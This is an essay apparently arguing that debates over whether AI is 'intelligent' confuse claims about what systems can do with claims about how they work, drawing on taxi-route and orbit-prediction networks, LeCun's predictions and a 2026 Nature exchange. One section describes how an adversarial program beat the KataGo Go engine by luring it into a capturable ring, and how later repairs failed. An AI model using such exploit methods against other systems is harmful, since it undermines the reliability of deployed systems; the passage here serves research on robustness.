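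LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about brains than about what "general" means. An ordinary laptop with a suitable learning program and unlimited time and memory would also be general in Hassabis's sense, so that sense doesn't set people apart. Nothing is general in LeCun's sense. Comparing the range of things that different systems can do is more useful. People can do far more kinds of things than Stockfish, but they can't find their way by echolocation, and most of their plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

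LeCun can deny that human intelligence is special and still care about mechanisms. He describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which any suitable machine could do. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in 2026 LeCun suggested language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. This view is closer to Chollet's, and it doesn't require a human mechanism either.

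### Assuming that the machine's way is better

Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him easily. By the same reasoning, an Olympic sprinter is not good at covering 100 metres, because a moped is faster. Whether someone is good at something depends on what they are compared with. Comparing Carlsen with a chess program such as Stockfish is right for a person who only wants the best move, but it is no more objective than comparing him with other people.

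A method isn't necessarily better because it isn't human, either. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers may be holding language models back by treating them too much like people, for example by assuming that models must reason in natural language or that tests written for humans are suitable for machines. Some of the alternatives may well be improvements, but researchers have to try them to find out. Reasoning in ordinary words, a human habit, seems to have helped language models a great deal with Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks.

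The models that add by rotating circles are mixed evidence for the value of inhuman methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three of them 10,000 sums. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. A patient child who had learned to carry could have got every sum right, though GPT-J might have done no better by carrying, which requires several steps in the right order.

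## What a system's workings tell us about what it will do

A person who defines intelligence by what a system can do still has a practical reason to learn how it works, because she can't test it in every situation. Suppose she tests a sundial on a hundred sunny afternoons and finds it about as accurate as a cheap watch. Someone who knows how a sundial works could tell her, without another test, that it will be useless at night.

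Ana would have needed to know that darkness mattered to think of testing it at night too, and people often learn which conditions matter by learning how a thing works. Shieber's argument about the Turing test shows that success on a random sample of questions is strong evidence of success on the rest of the pool. It is much weaker evidence of success under conditions outside the pool, or against an opponent who searches for the worst conditions.

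Tests can also miss rare failures. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random tests without a mistake. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 3,000 times a day. Before engineers approve a bridge, they calculate how much weight the steel can bear as well as driving lorries over it.

In this argument, how a system works is evidence about what it can do, not part of the definition of intelligence, so Ana can accept the argument without accepting Ben's definition.

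### Performance and competence

In a 2020 article on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone used the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language. Firestone warned that people and machines may perform differently because of limits that have little to do with competence, and may perform alike without the same competence. He recommended putting both under similar limits before comparing them.

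Competence in this sense differs slightly from capability, which depends on stated conditions. If the speaker is exhausted every evening, she has the competence to give a fluent speech but not the capability to give one after dinner. The difference matters for an experiment with taxis.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned records of New York taxi rides into lists of directions. Each list gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "northwest". They trained neural networks, of the kind behind language models, to predict the next turn. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random ones. On new trips, about 99% of each network's routes were drivable. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

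The researchers then interfered. At each step there was some chance that they would replace the network's choice with a different legal turn, picked at random, and let it carry on from there. (All the streets stayed open. The taxi just had to go a way the network had not chosen.)

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
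|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, about 32% of such routes would include at least one. 31% of the routes failed, so a single forced turn seems to have ruined a route nearly every time.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had incoherent maps. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same onward journeys should be possible from there. On a test of whether the networks followed this rule, the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

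*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a rerun with deeper networks, which did much better. The rerun also kept the test trips within the range of lengths used in training, so that trouble with long trips would not be mistaken for a bad map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then looked inside the original networks and found that the conclusion was only half right. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections. In the one trained on random routes, the figure was 99.6%, and that network also had an accurate record of which streets connected the intersections. To check that it used this map, they altered its internal numbers for the taxi's position, in effect moving the taxi to another intersection one step from its destination. In 93%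 of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn from there, which it never did without the change.

The network failed because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and late in a long trip the pattern for the current intersection can become weaker than the pattern for another. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at the other intersection. Training rides had started 9 moves from their destination, but half the trips used to draw the strange map started at least 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

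In Firestone's terms, the network trained on shortest routes performed almost perfectly with little competence, while the other was more competent than its performance showed. The ordinary test didn't distinguish them. But neither would have served a passenger well on a long trip, since even the network with the good map lost track of where it was.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which he could also use for problems that had nothing to do with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits would also find the law behind them.

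They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its accuracy was above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the distance makes no difference at all. When they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

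They also ran a small test on three commercial language models, with mostly poor results. This is weak evidence about whether those models can use Newton's law, because the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers they had to predict were forces.

The network is excellent at predicting orbits, so none of this is a problem if that is the goal. Ana cares about its method only because a different method might also have worked on the second task.

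*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of what had gone wrong. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with no indication that label 3,000 is next to label 3,001, and it never learned to represent distances accurately. When the researchers used ordinary numbers instead, a network that could use 100 earlier positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. One that could use only the last two positions represented the forces in Newton's theory almost perfectly.

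However, the network that fitted ellipses was better at predicting orbits, the one task both networks performed, because small errors in the latest positions affected it less. Physicists may prefer the mechanism of the network that represented forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that this network would do better in situations unlike its training, but they didn't test this.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

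KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, an adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo over and over, and could consult that copy's network when choosing its moves. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

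The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 steps per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. With ten million steps per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

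KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. Soon the original adversary almost never won, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs.

| Repair | Steps of search per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
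|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched little, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. None of the repaired programs was safe from attack, even though people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring.

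The last repair tested an explanation for the fault. KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause was its convolutional network, a design that combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might misjudge very large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a different design, and it had the same weakness, so the explanation was apparently wrong, though it was reasonable and specific.

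These results show that a long record of wins against ordinary opponents can reveal little about how a system will do against an unusual one. However, they give little support for examining a system's workings, because a program found KataGo's weakness by playing against it. They are also consistent with a capability-based definition. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to play good Go but beatable by people who know how to exploit the weakness, and both facts are about what it can do.

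### What next-word prediction was supposed to rule out

So far, a system's mechanism has been a reason to distrust its good results. People have also used mechanism to predict that a system would never produce good results, and those predictions have often been wrong about language models.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing the things they write about. They argued that if an islander being chased by a bear asked how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus would have no useful answer. Language models trained on text soon gave sensible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller could reply that the models had read about bears and the octopus had not, and that their main claim was about meaning. That reply may protect the main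 claim, but they can no longer use bad advice as evidence for it.

Yann LeCun gave another example on a podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun thought that no text explained this, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would not learn it. By 2023, language models were correctly answering the question of what happens to the object.

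In 2023 LeCun also put forward a more general argument. If each word has a probability e of going wrong, an answer of n words is entirely right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a language model made one mistake per thousand words, and its mistakes were independent and it could never recover from one, a 5,000-word answer would be right less than 1% of the time. But language models now write much longer stretches of reasoning, correct some of their mistakes along the way, and reach the right answer, even in mathematical proofs.

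Errors did build up as LeCun feared in Liu and colleagues' first orbit networks, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The researchers largely fixed this by adding small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle them.

Today's models still produce their answers one word at a time, which is the feature LeCun's calculation relied on. This is true even if their further training means they are no longer next-word predictors.

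### Good and bad inferences from mechanism

LeCun was wrong about the table, but his example was valuable because he predicted a specific failure that anyone could check. The claim "Language models will never really understand" includes no specific prediction, so no result can count against it. It also doesn't help Ana decide what to use a model for.

An inference from how a system works can be tested if it predicts a specific failure, but that does not make it likely to be true. The failed predictions about language models were based on the training task, or on the fact that the models write one word at a time, and left out what the network might learn. Similarly, someone who reasoned only from the fact that natural selection favours survival and reproduction would not have predicted that humans would do algebra.

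Beckmann and colleagues reasoned from a weak pattern they had found inside a particular network. They could predict that it would cause trouble late in a trip when the destination was still far away, and they could show that strengthening the pattern reduced the trouble. The prediction about the sundial is good for a similar reason, since we know that a sundial works only by sunlight.

Finding one weakness that a situation exposes is enough to show that a system will fail there, but showing that a kind of system can never do something requires ruling out every way it might learn to do it. Shieber could do this for look-up tables because a table can answer only by looking up a stored response, and the table required would not fit in the universe. Nobody can yet list all the ways a large neural network might answer a question.

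### The comparison with behaviourism

Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that AI evaluation is now where psychology was before the late 1950s. In 1913 the psychologist John B. Watson called on his colleagues to study only observable behaviour, a programme known as behaviourism. Behaviourism made experiments more rigorous, but it excluded explanations that mentioned rules or images in the mind.

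Some findings were hard to explain without referring to mental processes. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug", then a picture of two. The children called them "wugs", a word they could not have heard before, so they must have been applying a rule. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were turning the object in their heads.

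Konigsberg thinks AI researchers repeat the behaviourists' mistake when they treat a high score on a "reasoning" test as proof of reasoning, since other mechanisms could produce the same answers. Konigsberg wants researchers to separate claims about performance from claims about reasoning or understanding, and to support the second kind with evidence of how the system produces its answers. They could get some of that evidence by examining or disabling parts of a network, or by watching how its abilities develop during training.

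They would also need theories about how different mechanisms fail. According to Konigsberg, a system that reasons should cope well when a problem has a familiar structure and new content, and struggle when the structure is new. A system that has memorized its answers should do the opposite. This is the most useful of the proposals for Ana, because she could use it to predict where a system will fail. The main accusation doesn't apply to her, since she claims only that a system can do certain things.

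Much of Konigsberg's evidence is behavioural. In one example, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and the scores of language models from 2023 or earlier fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers learned about the models by changing the questions and reading the answers, just as Berko learned about children. Konigsberg takes the lower scores as a sign of memorizing, arguing that someone who understands arithmetic would not be confused. But irrelevant numbers also mislead many schoolchildren, who answer 36 when told that a ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is.

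Konigsberg is therefore criticising a narrow kind of test, a fixed list of questions with each answer marked right or wrong. Konigsberg accepts that behavioural evidence in general is indispensable, and proposes to add to it rather than replace it.

One reply is that evidence about mechanism depends on behaviour at least as much. In the first taxi study, Vafa and colleagues used a probe to read the taxi's position from inside the network trained on shortest routes, and the probe was right 91% of the time. The network still went wrong after a single forced turn, so the probe's accuracy was not enough to show that it had a good map. The later study used a stricter test that scored each intersection separately. In their orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues warn that what researchers find inside a model may not reflect how it behaves on new data. The evidence that the other taxi network uses its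 map is convincing because the taxi turned a different way when researchers changed the position inside the network.

Even a correct account of a mechanism may not show which system is more capable. Beckmann and colleagues also examined two smaller networks trained on random routes. These networks had maps about as good as the large network's, but they made fewer illegal turns and coped better with detours because they lost their place less often. Someone who compared only the maps would have had no reason to prefer either smaller network to the large one.

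## How arguments go wrong when the two definitions are mixed

Evidence about how a system works can support a claim about what it will do, but only if someone explains the connection. Many arguments about AI skip the explanation because "intelligent", or a related word such as "reasoning", changes its meaning halfway through. This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses so that the conclusion does not follow. An obvious example is "Nothing light is dark, feathers are light, so no feather is dark." The change is harder to notice with "intelligent" because a person who is intelligent in one sense is usually intelligent in the other.

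### "It only predicts words, so it can't do that"

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Predicting the next word is not reasoning.
3. A language model therefore cannot solve problems that people solve by reasoning. (*Faulty step*)

Arguing that language models can't solve certain problems because predicting words isn't reasoning mixes the two definitions. It draws a conclusion about what the models can do from a claim about how they work. Even if word prediction isn't reasoning, it might still solve the problems, just as Deep Blue won at chess without thinking like a grandmaster.

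*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a closely related mistake the Redescription Fallacy. Someone describes a system in unflattering low-level terms, such as statistics or word prediction, and concludes that it can't have some mental ability. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Gilestro makes the same point in *The Mimicry Trap* about brains, which can reason even though no single brain cell can.

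The low-level description may be accurate. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that engineers train language models to predict tokens (words or parts of words), but argues that calling the models "just" next-token predictors underrates them. Grzankowski also quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who describes the models as next-token predictors but says this is enough to solve "previously unseen reasoning problems".

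An argument of this kind can succeed if someone shows that the process could not produce the result, as Shieber did for look-up tables by calculating how large they would have to be. Nobody has done this for word prediction, so critics point to particular failures instead. One reader, commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports' post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), describes a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example.

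The reader thinks the models get the labels wrong because they know about text and not about the world. Another reader suspects that companies trained the parts that handle images separately and joined them on later, and expects the problem to disappear within one to three years. The failure alone can't show which explanation is right. Training the parts together might show this, because it should fix the labels if the second explanation is correct.

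Researchers can avoid the mistake by stating exactly what they claim. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that language models' confidence and the length of their explanations shifted systematically when one feature of the situation changed. The paper anticipates the objection that the models are only predicting words. It responds that word prediction explains how a model produced its text, while the finding is about what the text was like. A model that wrote equally plausible text whatever the situation would not have shown this pattern.

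### "It gets the right answer, so it thinks as we do"

1. People who add 36 and 59 on paper carry the 1.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly.
3. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore carries the 1. (*Faulty step*)

We know that this conclusion is false because Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model and found a different method, but in most cases nobody has looked. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a test called SCAN, in which a neural network has to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. The test includes combinations of words that were not in the network's training data. Early networks did badly, but many later ones got good or perfect scores. They may have learned to handle words as separate symbols and combine them by rules, as some philosophers think people do, or they may have learned to combine words without such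 symbols. Either method could produce the same scores, so the scores don't show which one the networks use.

This matters to researchers who want to survey language models instead of people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot to complete the sentence "Mao Zedong was...". A person's answer would reflect their opinion of Mao, but the chatbot's answer reflects which words are likely to come next, based on the text it learned from. Language models may also change their answers after trivial changes in wording that people would ignore, which is evidence that those answers don't express a settled opinion.

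The paper goes further and concludes that a language model has no opinions or beliefs, because it "just models a distribution of token sequences". This is the Redescription Fallacy, unless someone also shows that a system which models sequences of words can't have opinions or beliefs.

A right answer does support the weaker conclusion that the system has some method that works for this problem, but that method may not be one that people use.

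### Changing the test after a machine has passed it

1. A machine that beat the world chess champion would be intelligent.
2. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.
3. Deep Blue won by searching through millions of positions.
4. Deep Blue is therefore not intelligent. (*Faulty step*)

Anyone who accepts the first two statements has to conclude that Deep Blue is intelligent. They can avoid this by withdrawing the first statement, but they can't keep it and reject Deep Blue for its method, because the statement sets no conditions about method. People in AI call this habit the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

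Gilestro, who studies insect behaviour, finds the same habit in research on animals. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another. According to Gilestro, sceptics attributed this behaviour to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialized adaptation, and for decades they changed what they required after each new demonstration.

Turing gave a psychological reason for this in a 1948 report. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, by Proudfoot, quotes the passage. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. One man may therefore consider a machine intelligent when another does not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

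Turing suggested an experiment with a "paper machine", a set of chess instructions that a person carries out with pencil and paper. A poor chess player plays against someone in another room, who is either a second poor player or a person operating the paper machine. Turing had tried a version of this and thought the player might find it quite hard to tell which opponent he had. The operator, who knows the instructions, would presumably be less impressed by the machine's moves.

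Proudfoot takes Turing to mean that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. If so, a program could stop being intelligent when its users learned how it worked. One could also read Turing's remark as a point about psychology, that people stop *calling* a machine intelligent once they understand it, whether or not it is. On both readings, the machine plays just as well after people learn its rules.

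Changing a test is sometimes reasonable. Some people chose chess as a test because they thought only a machine with broad abilities could play it well. Deep Blue proved them wrong, since it played well but could do nothing else. It made sense for them to look for a better test of broad abilities, because they were still asking what a machine can do. The mistake is to start asking how the machine works, and to write as if the old test had been about that all along.

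Gilestro proposes that sceptics say what evidence would convince them that a system is doing more than imitating intelligence. They must choose this evidence before the results come in, and it must be something that a researcher could look for and that would also count in favour of a person or an animal. Gilestro prefers to define intelligence by capability, but someone with a mechanism-based definition can meet these conditions too. Ben could require a system to compare predicted futures, and say what he would accept as evidence that it does. If the evidence that the Sokoban network compares routes held up, he would then have to accept the network as intelligent or admit that he was adding a requirement.

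### Contradicting each other without disagreeing

1. Ana says that the chess program is intelligent.
2. Ben says that the chess program is not intelligent.
3. At least one of them is therefore wrong. (*Faulty step*)

If Ana means the program finds excellent moves, and Ben means it doesn't understand them, they could both be right. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, retells a story by the philosopher William James about a man who walks round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel moves too, so it always faces him from the other side of the trunk. Some people say he goes round the squirrel, because he is first to the north of it, then east, south and west. Others say he doesn't, because he is never behind it. Once they notice that they mean different things by "going round", they have nothing left to argue about.

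Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Many disputes are only partly verbal. Ana and Ben might also disagree about whether the program could learn a new variant of chess, and agreeing on what "intelligent" means would not settle that. A verbal dispute can have serious consequences. If a contract gives a company certain rights until AGI arrives, the meaning of "AGI" may be worth billions of dollars.

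*The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published in Tech Policy Press, describes intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible", but allows that readers may describe it differently. It replies to a commentary in *Nature* that defines general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. The article denies the commentary's claim that language models are intelligent, but both could be correct because they define intelligence differently.

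### The exchange in *Nature*

That commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues from the behaviour of language models that they already have general intelligence. Feser and Maudlin also criticized it. *Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who set out their case more fully online in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Vannacci's letter, *AI and the human mind* (2026), raised a different objection, that we already know how language models produce their text. All of these pieces make more than one kind of claim.

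| Claim | Made by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do | Chen and colleagues | Meaning |
| Today's language models have this ability | Chen and colleagues | Capability |
| A system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances | Chen and colleagues | Meaning |
| General intelligence does not require a body | Chen and colleagues | Meaning |
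| Chen and colleagues have changed what "AGI" originally meant | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Meaning |
| Language models are unreliable and struggle with long chains of reasoning | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Capability |
| Language models reach the same judgements as people by different processes | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Mechanism |
| Language models work by statistical prediction | Vannacci | Mechanism |
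| A system whose known mechanism explains its behaviour gives us no reason to call it intelligent | Vannacci | Meaning |

### Human tasks without a human body

Chen and colleagues' definition is a stipulation, which is reasonable for many purposes. Whether language models met it in February 2026 is a question of fact. According to Johnson, who wrote about their commentary for the University of California, they distinguish three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought the best models had reached the first two.

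That is good evidence about a great many tasks, but "almost all" is a high standard. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, and many ordinary jobs depend on remembering what happened last week.

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that this shows "an anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, found the reply puzzling because Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. Packing a suitcase takes both thought and movement, so a system without a body can't do it. If packing counts as a cognitive task, the critics are applying Chen and colleagues' own definition. Chen and colleagues could say that movement isn't cognitive, but that would refine their definition without showing that the critics are biased. Requiring a body also isn't the same as requiring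 a human body, since octopuses have bodies too.

They also ask us to imagine an alien that has no body and communicates by radio, which most people would probably call intelligent. Another reader, Will Conner, objects that the example shows only that something without a body could be intelligent, whereas the commentary is about *general* intelligence. Their other example, the physicist Stephen Hawking, did have a body.

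They make a similar mistake when they answer the objection that language models have no internal representation of the physical world. They say a system has a world model if it can correctly answer "what if" questions. The objection was about mechanism, but they answer it by redefining "world model" as a capability. Their definition is still useful because it can be tested. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would fail the test, since a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin its route.

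On false statements, or "hallucinations", they point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. This is true, but comparing capabilities requires knowing how often people and language models make such mistakes and whether anyone can predict them. One Daily Nous reader notes that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, and thinks a language model can't. If that is right, it is a difference in capability, whatever the cause. Another reader objects that a language model doesn't hallucinate but picks a wrong statistical association. That is a claim about mechanism, and it doesn't by itself show that the mistakes are more frequent or more serious.

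### Unreliable, or merely different?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and say that high scores on well-known tests don't show that a system has this ability. They mention medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to their inputs. They also cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Under that definition, this is the right kind of objection, although the 2023 studies describe much weaker systems than today's.

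Quattrociocchi and colleagues then object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. They are right, but under Legg and Hutter's definition, the way to find out is to test the pigeons on other tasks. A pigeon that did well in every environment would get a high score whatever process it used, so someone who adopts this definition can't then deny that the pigeon is intelligent because of that process.

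Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say that process matters only as evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations. That would be a legitimate reason to consider process, and one of their examples almost supports it. In a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources, the two often gave the same final ratings but relied on different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models gave confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference in process hidden by the matching answers. But confidence is part of an answer, and a tester can penalize overconfidence. The example therefore supports their complaint about reliability without requiring a mechanism-based definition.

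Quattrociocchi and colleagues summarize their case by saying that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Suppose language models became reliable in every environment anyone tried. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues would then call the models intelligent, the word "statistical" adds nothing to their complaint about reliability. If they would still refuse, they aren't using Legg and Hutter's definition.

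The critics also list "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI and object that language models lack persistent goals. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require agents to choose their own goals. The critics may want to add that requirement, but they should say that they are adding it, since they accuse the other side of changing the definition.

### When the mechanism is already known

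Vannacci thinks Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as two black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, so attributing intelligence to people is the best explanation we have for what they do. We do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that a system whose architecture and training goal we know may be complex but is not mysterious.

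The claim about mechanism is only partly true. Engineers know how they trained the models, but they don't know in detail what the models learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original commentary, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". For example, both taxi networks learned to predict the next turn, but only one acquired an accurate map, and nobody could tell which from the training task alone.

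Even a complete explanation of how a system works would not by itself show that the system is unintelligent. The system can still do the same things once they are explained, so the explanation doesn't change whether it meets a capability-based definition. Whether it meets a mechanism-based definition depends on the mechanism, which might turn out to be reasoning or planning. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in terms of brain cells, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

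Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain. Someone who completely understood a computer could never find such behaviour, because the mechanism explains everything the computer does. Turing's second man, who has found out the rules, couldn't find it in any machine either. Vannacci could ask instead whether we need to mention concepts or plans to explain what a model does. Researchers can investigate that by changing a network's internal map or plan, as they did with the taxi and Sokoban networks.

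### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems that language models had solved. They argue that some had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they add that the models had mostly searched existing techniques and recombined them quickly.

Later results went much further. Live Science (September 2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem found by its AI agents. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November 2026 and was also found with AI.

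Mathematicians had not overlooked these problems, so obscurity can't explain why AI could solve them. At least in mathematics, the claim that AI struggles with long chains of reasoning is also out of date, and AI seems to have reached the third of Chen and colleagues' levels, which they did not claim it had reached in February.

The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability, because a system that can solve a famous problem may still make simple mistakes elsewhere. People had also formulated these problems and decided that they were worth solving. The proofs don't affect Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, though profits depend on much besides what AI can do.

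None of this changes the claims about mechanism. A proof-checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so it would accept the same proof whether a person found it in a flash of insight or a program found it by trying steps at random. Ben can accept every proof and still ask how the agents found them. To find out, he would need records of their work or experiments on the networks.

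The proofs also don't refute the claim that AI only recombines existing techniques. Human mathematicians build on existing techniques too, and the critics haven't said how different a technique must be to count as new.

### Doing without the word

The blog post *Taboo Your Words* recommends dealing with such confusions by avoiding the disputed word. In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry that nobody hears anything, and they find that they agree. The post advises people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead, which is close to the distinction between capability and mechanism.

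Chalmers recommends a similar method. The two sides stop using the word and its synonyms, then look for something that they still disagree about. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably verbal. Combined with Gilestro's demand for evidence, this gives a procedure that anyone can follow:

1. Say which system you mean, and under what conditions. As Gilestro points out, people use "LLM" for a network that has only learned to predict text, for a chatbot, and for an agent with tools and a memory.
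2. Replace "intelligent" with what you mean, whether that is something the system can do, a way in which it works, or a view about how people should use the word.
3. Say what evidence would change your mind, preferably before you see any.
4. If you use a claim about how the system works to support a claim about what it can do, or the other way round, explain the connection.

Chalmers allows that a disagreement can be real even if people can't state it without the disputed word. In a language with only one moral word, for example, people who agreed not to use it couldn't state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. Some people may feel that "understanding" is equally basic and that no description of behaviour or machinery could replace it. They can keep the word, but they should say what would convince them that a system has understanding, or admit that nothing would.

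Suppose a government proposes to let a language model decide appeals, using the same documents that judges see. An opponent says, "It isn't intelligent. It only predicts text." A reader of Leiter Reports gives her some support, reporting that language models decide cases more like law students than like real judges. According to the reader, this is because judges, especially in appeal courts, often act on reasons they don't write down, and the models learn only from what judges write.

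The opponent may mean that the model would reach different decisions from experienced judges. Researchers could test this by giving both the same new cases and comparing their decisions. But she should first ask whether agreeing with judges is the goal. Disagreeing with them counts against the model if their unwritten reasons include good sense about a ruling's consequences, but it may count in the model's favour if those reasons include dislike of a particular lawyer.

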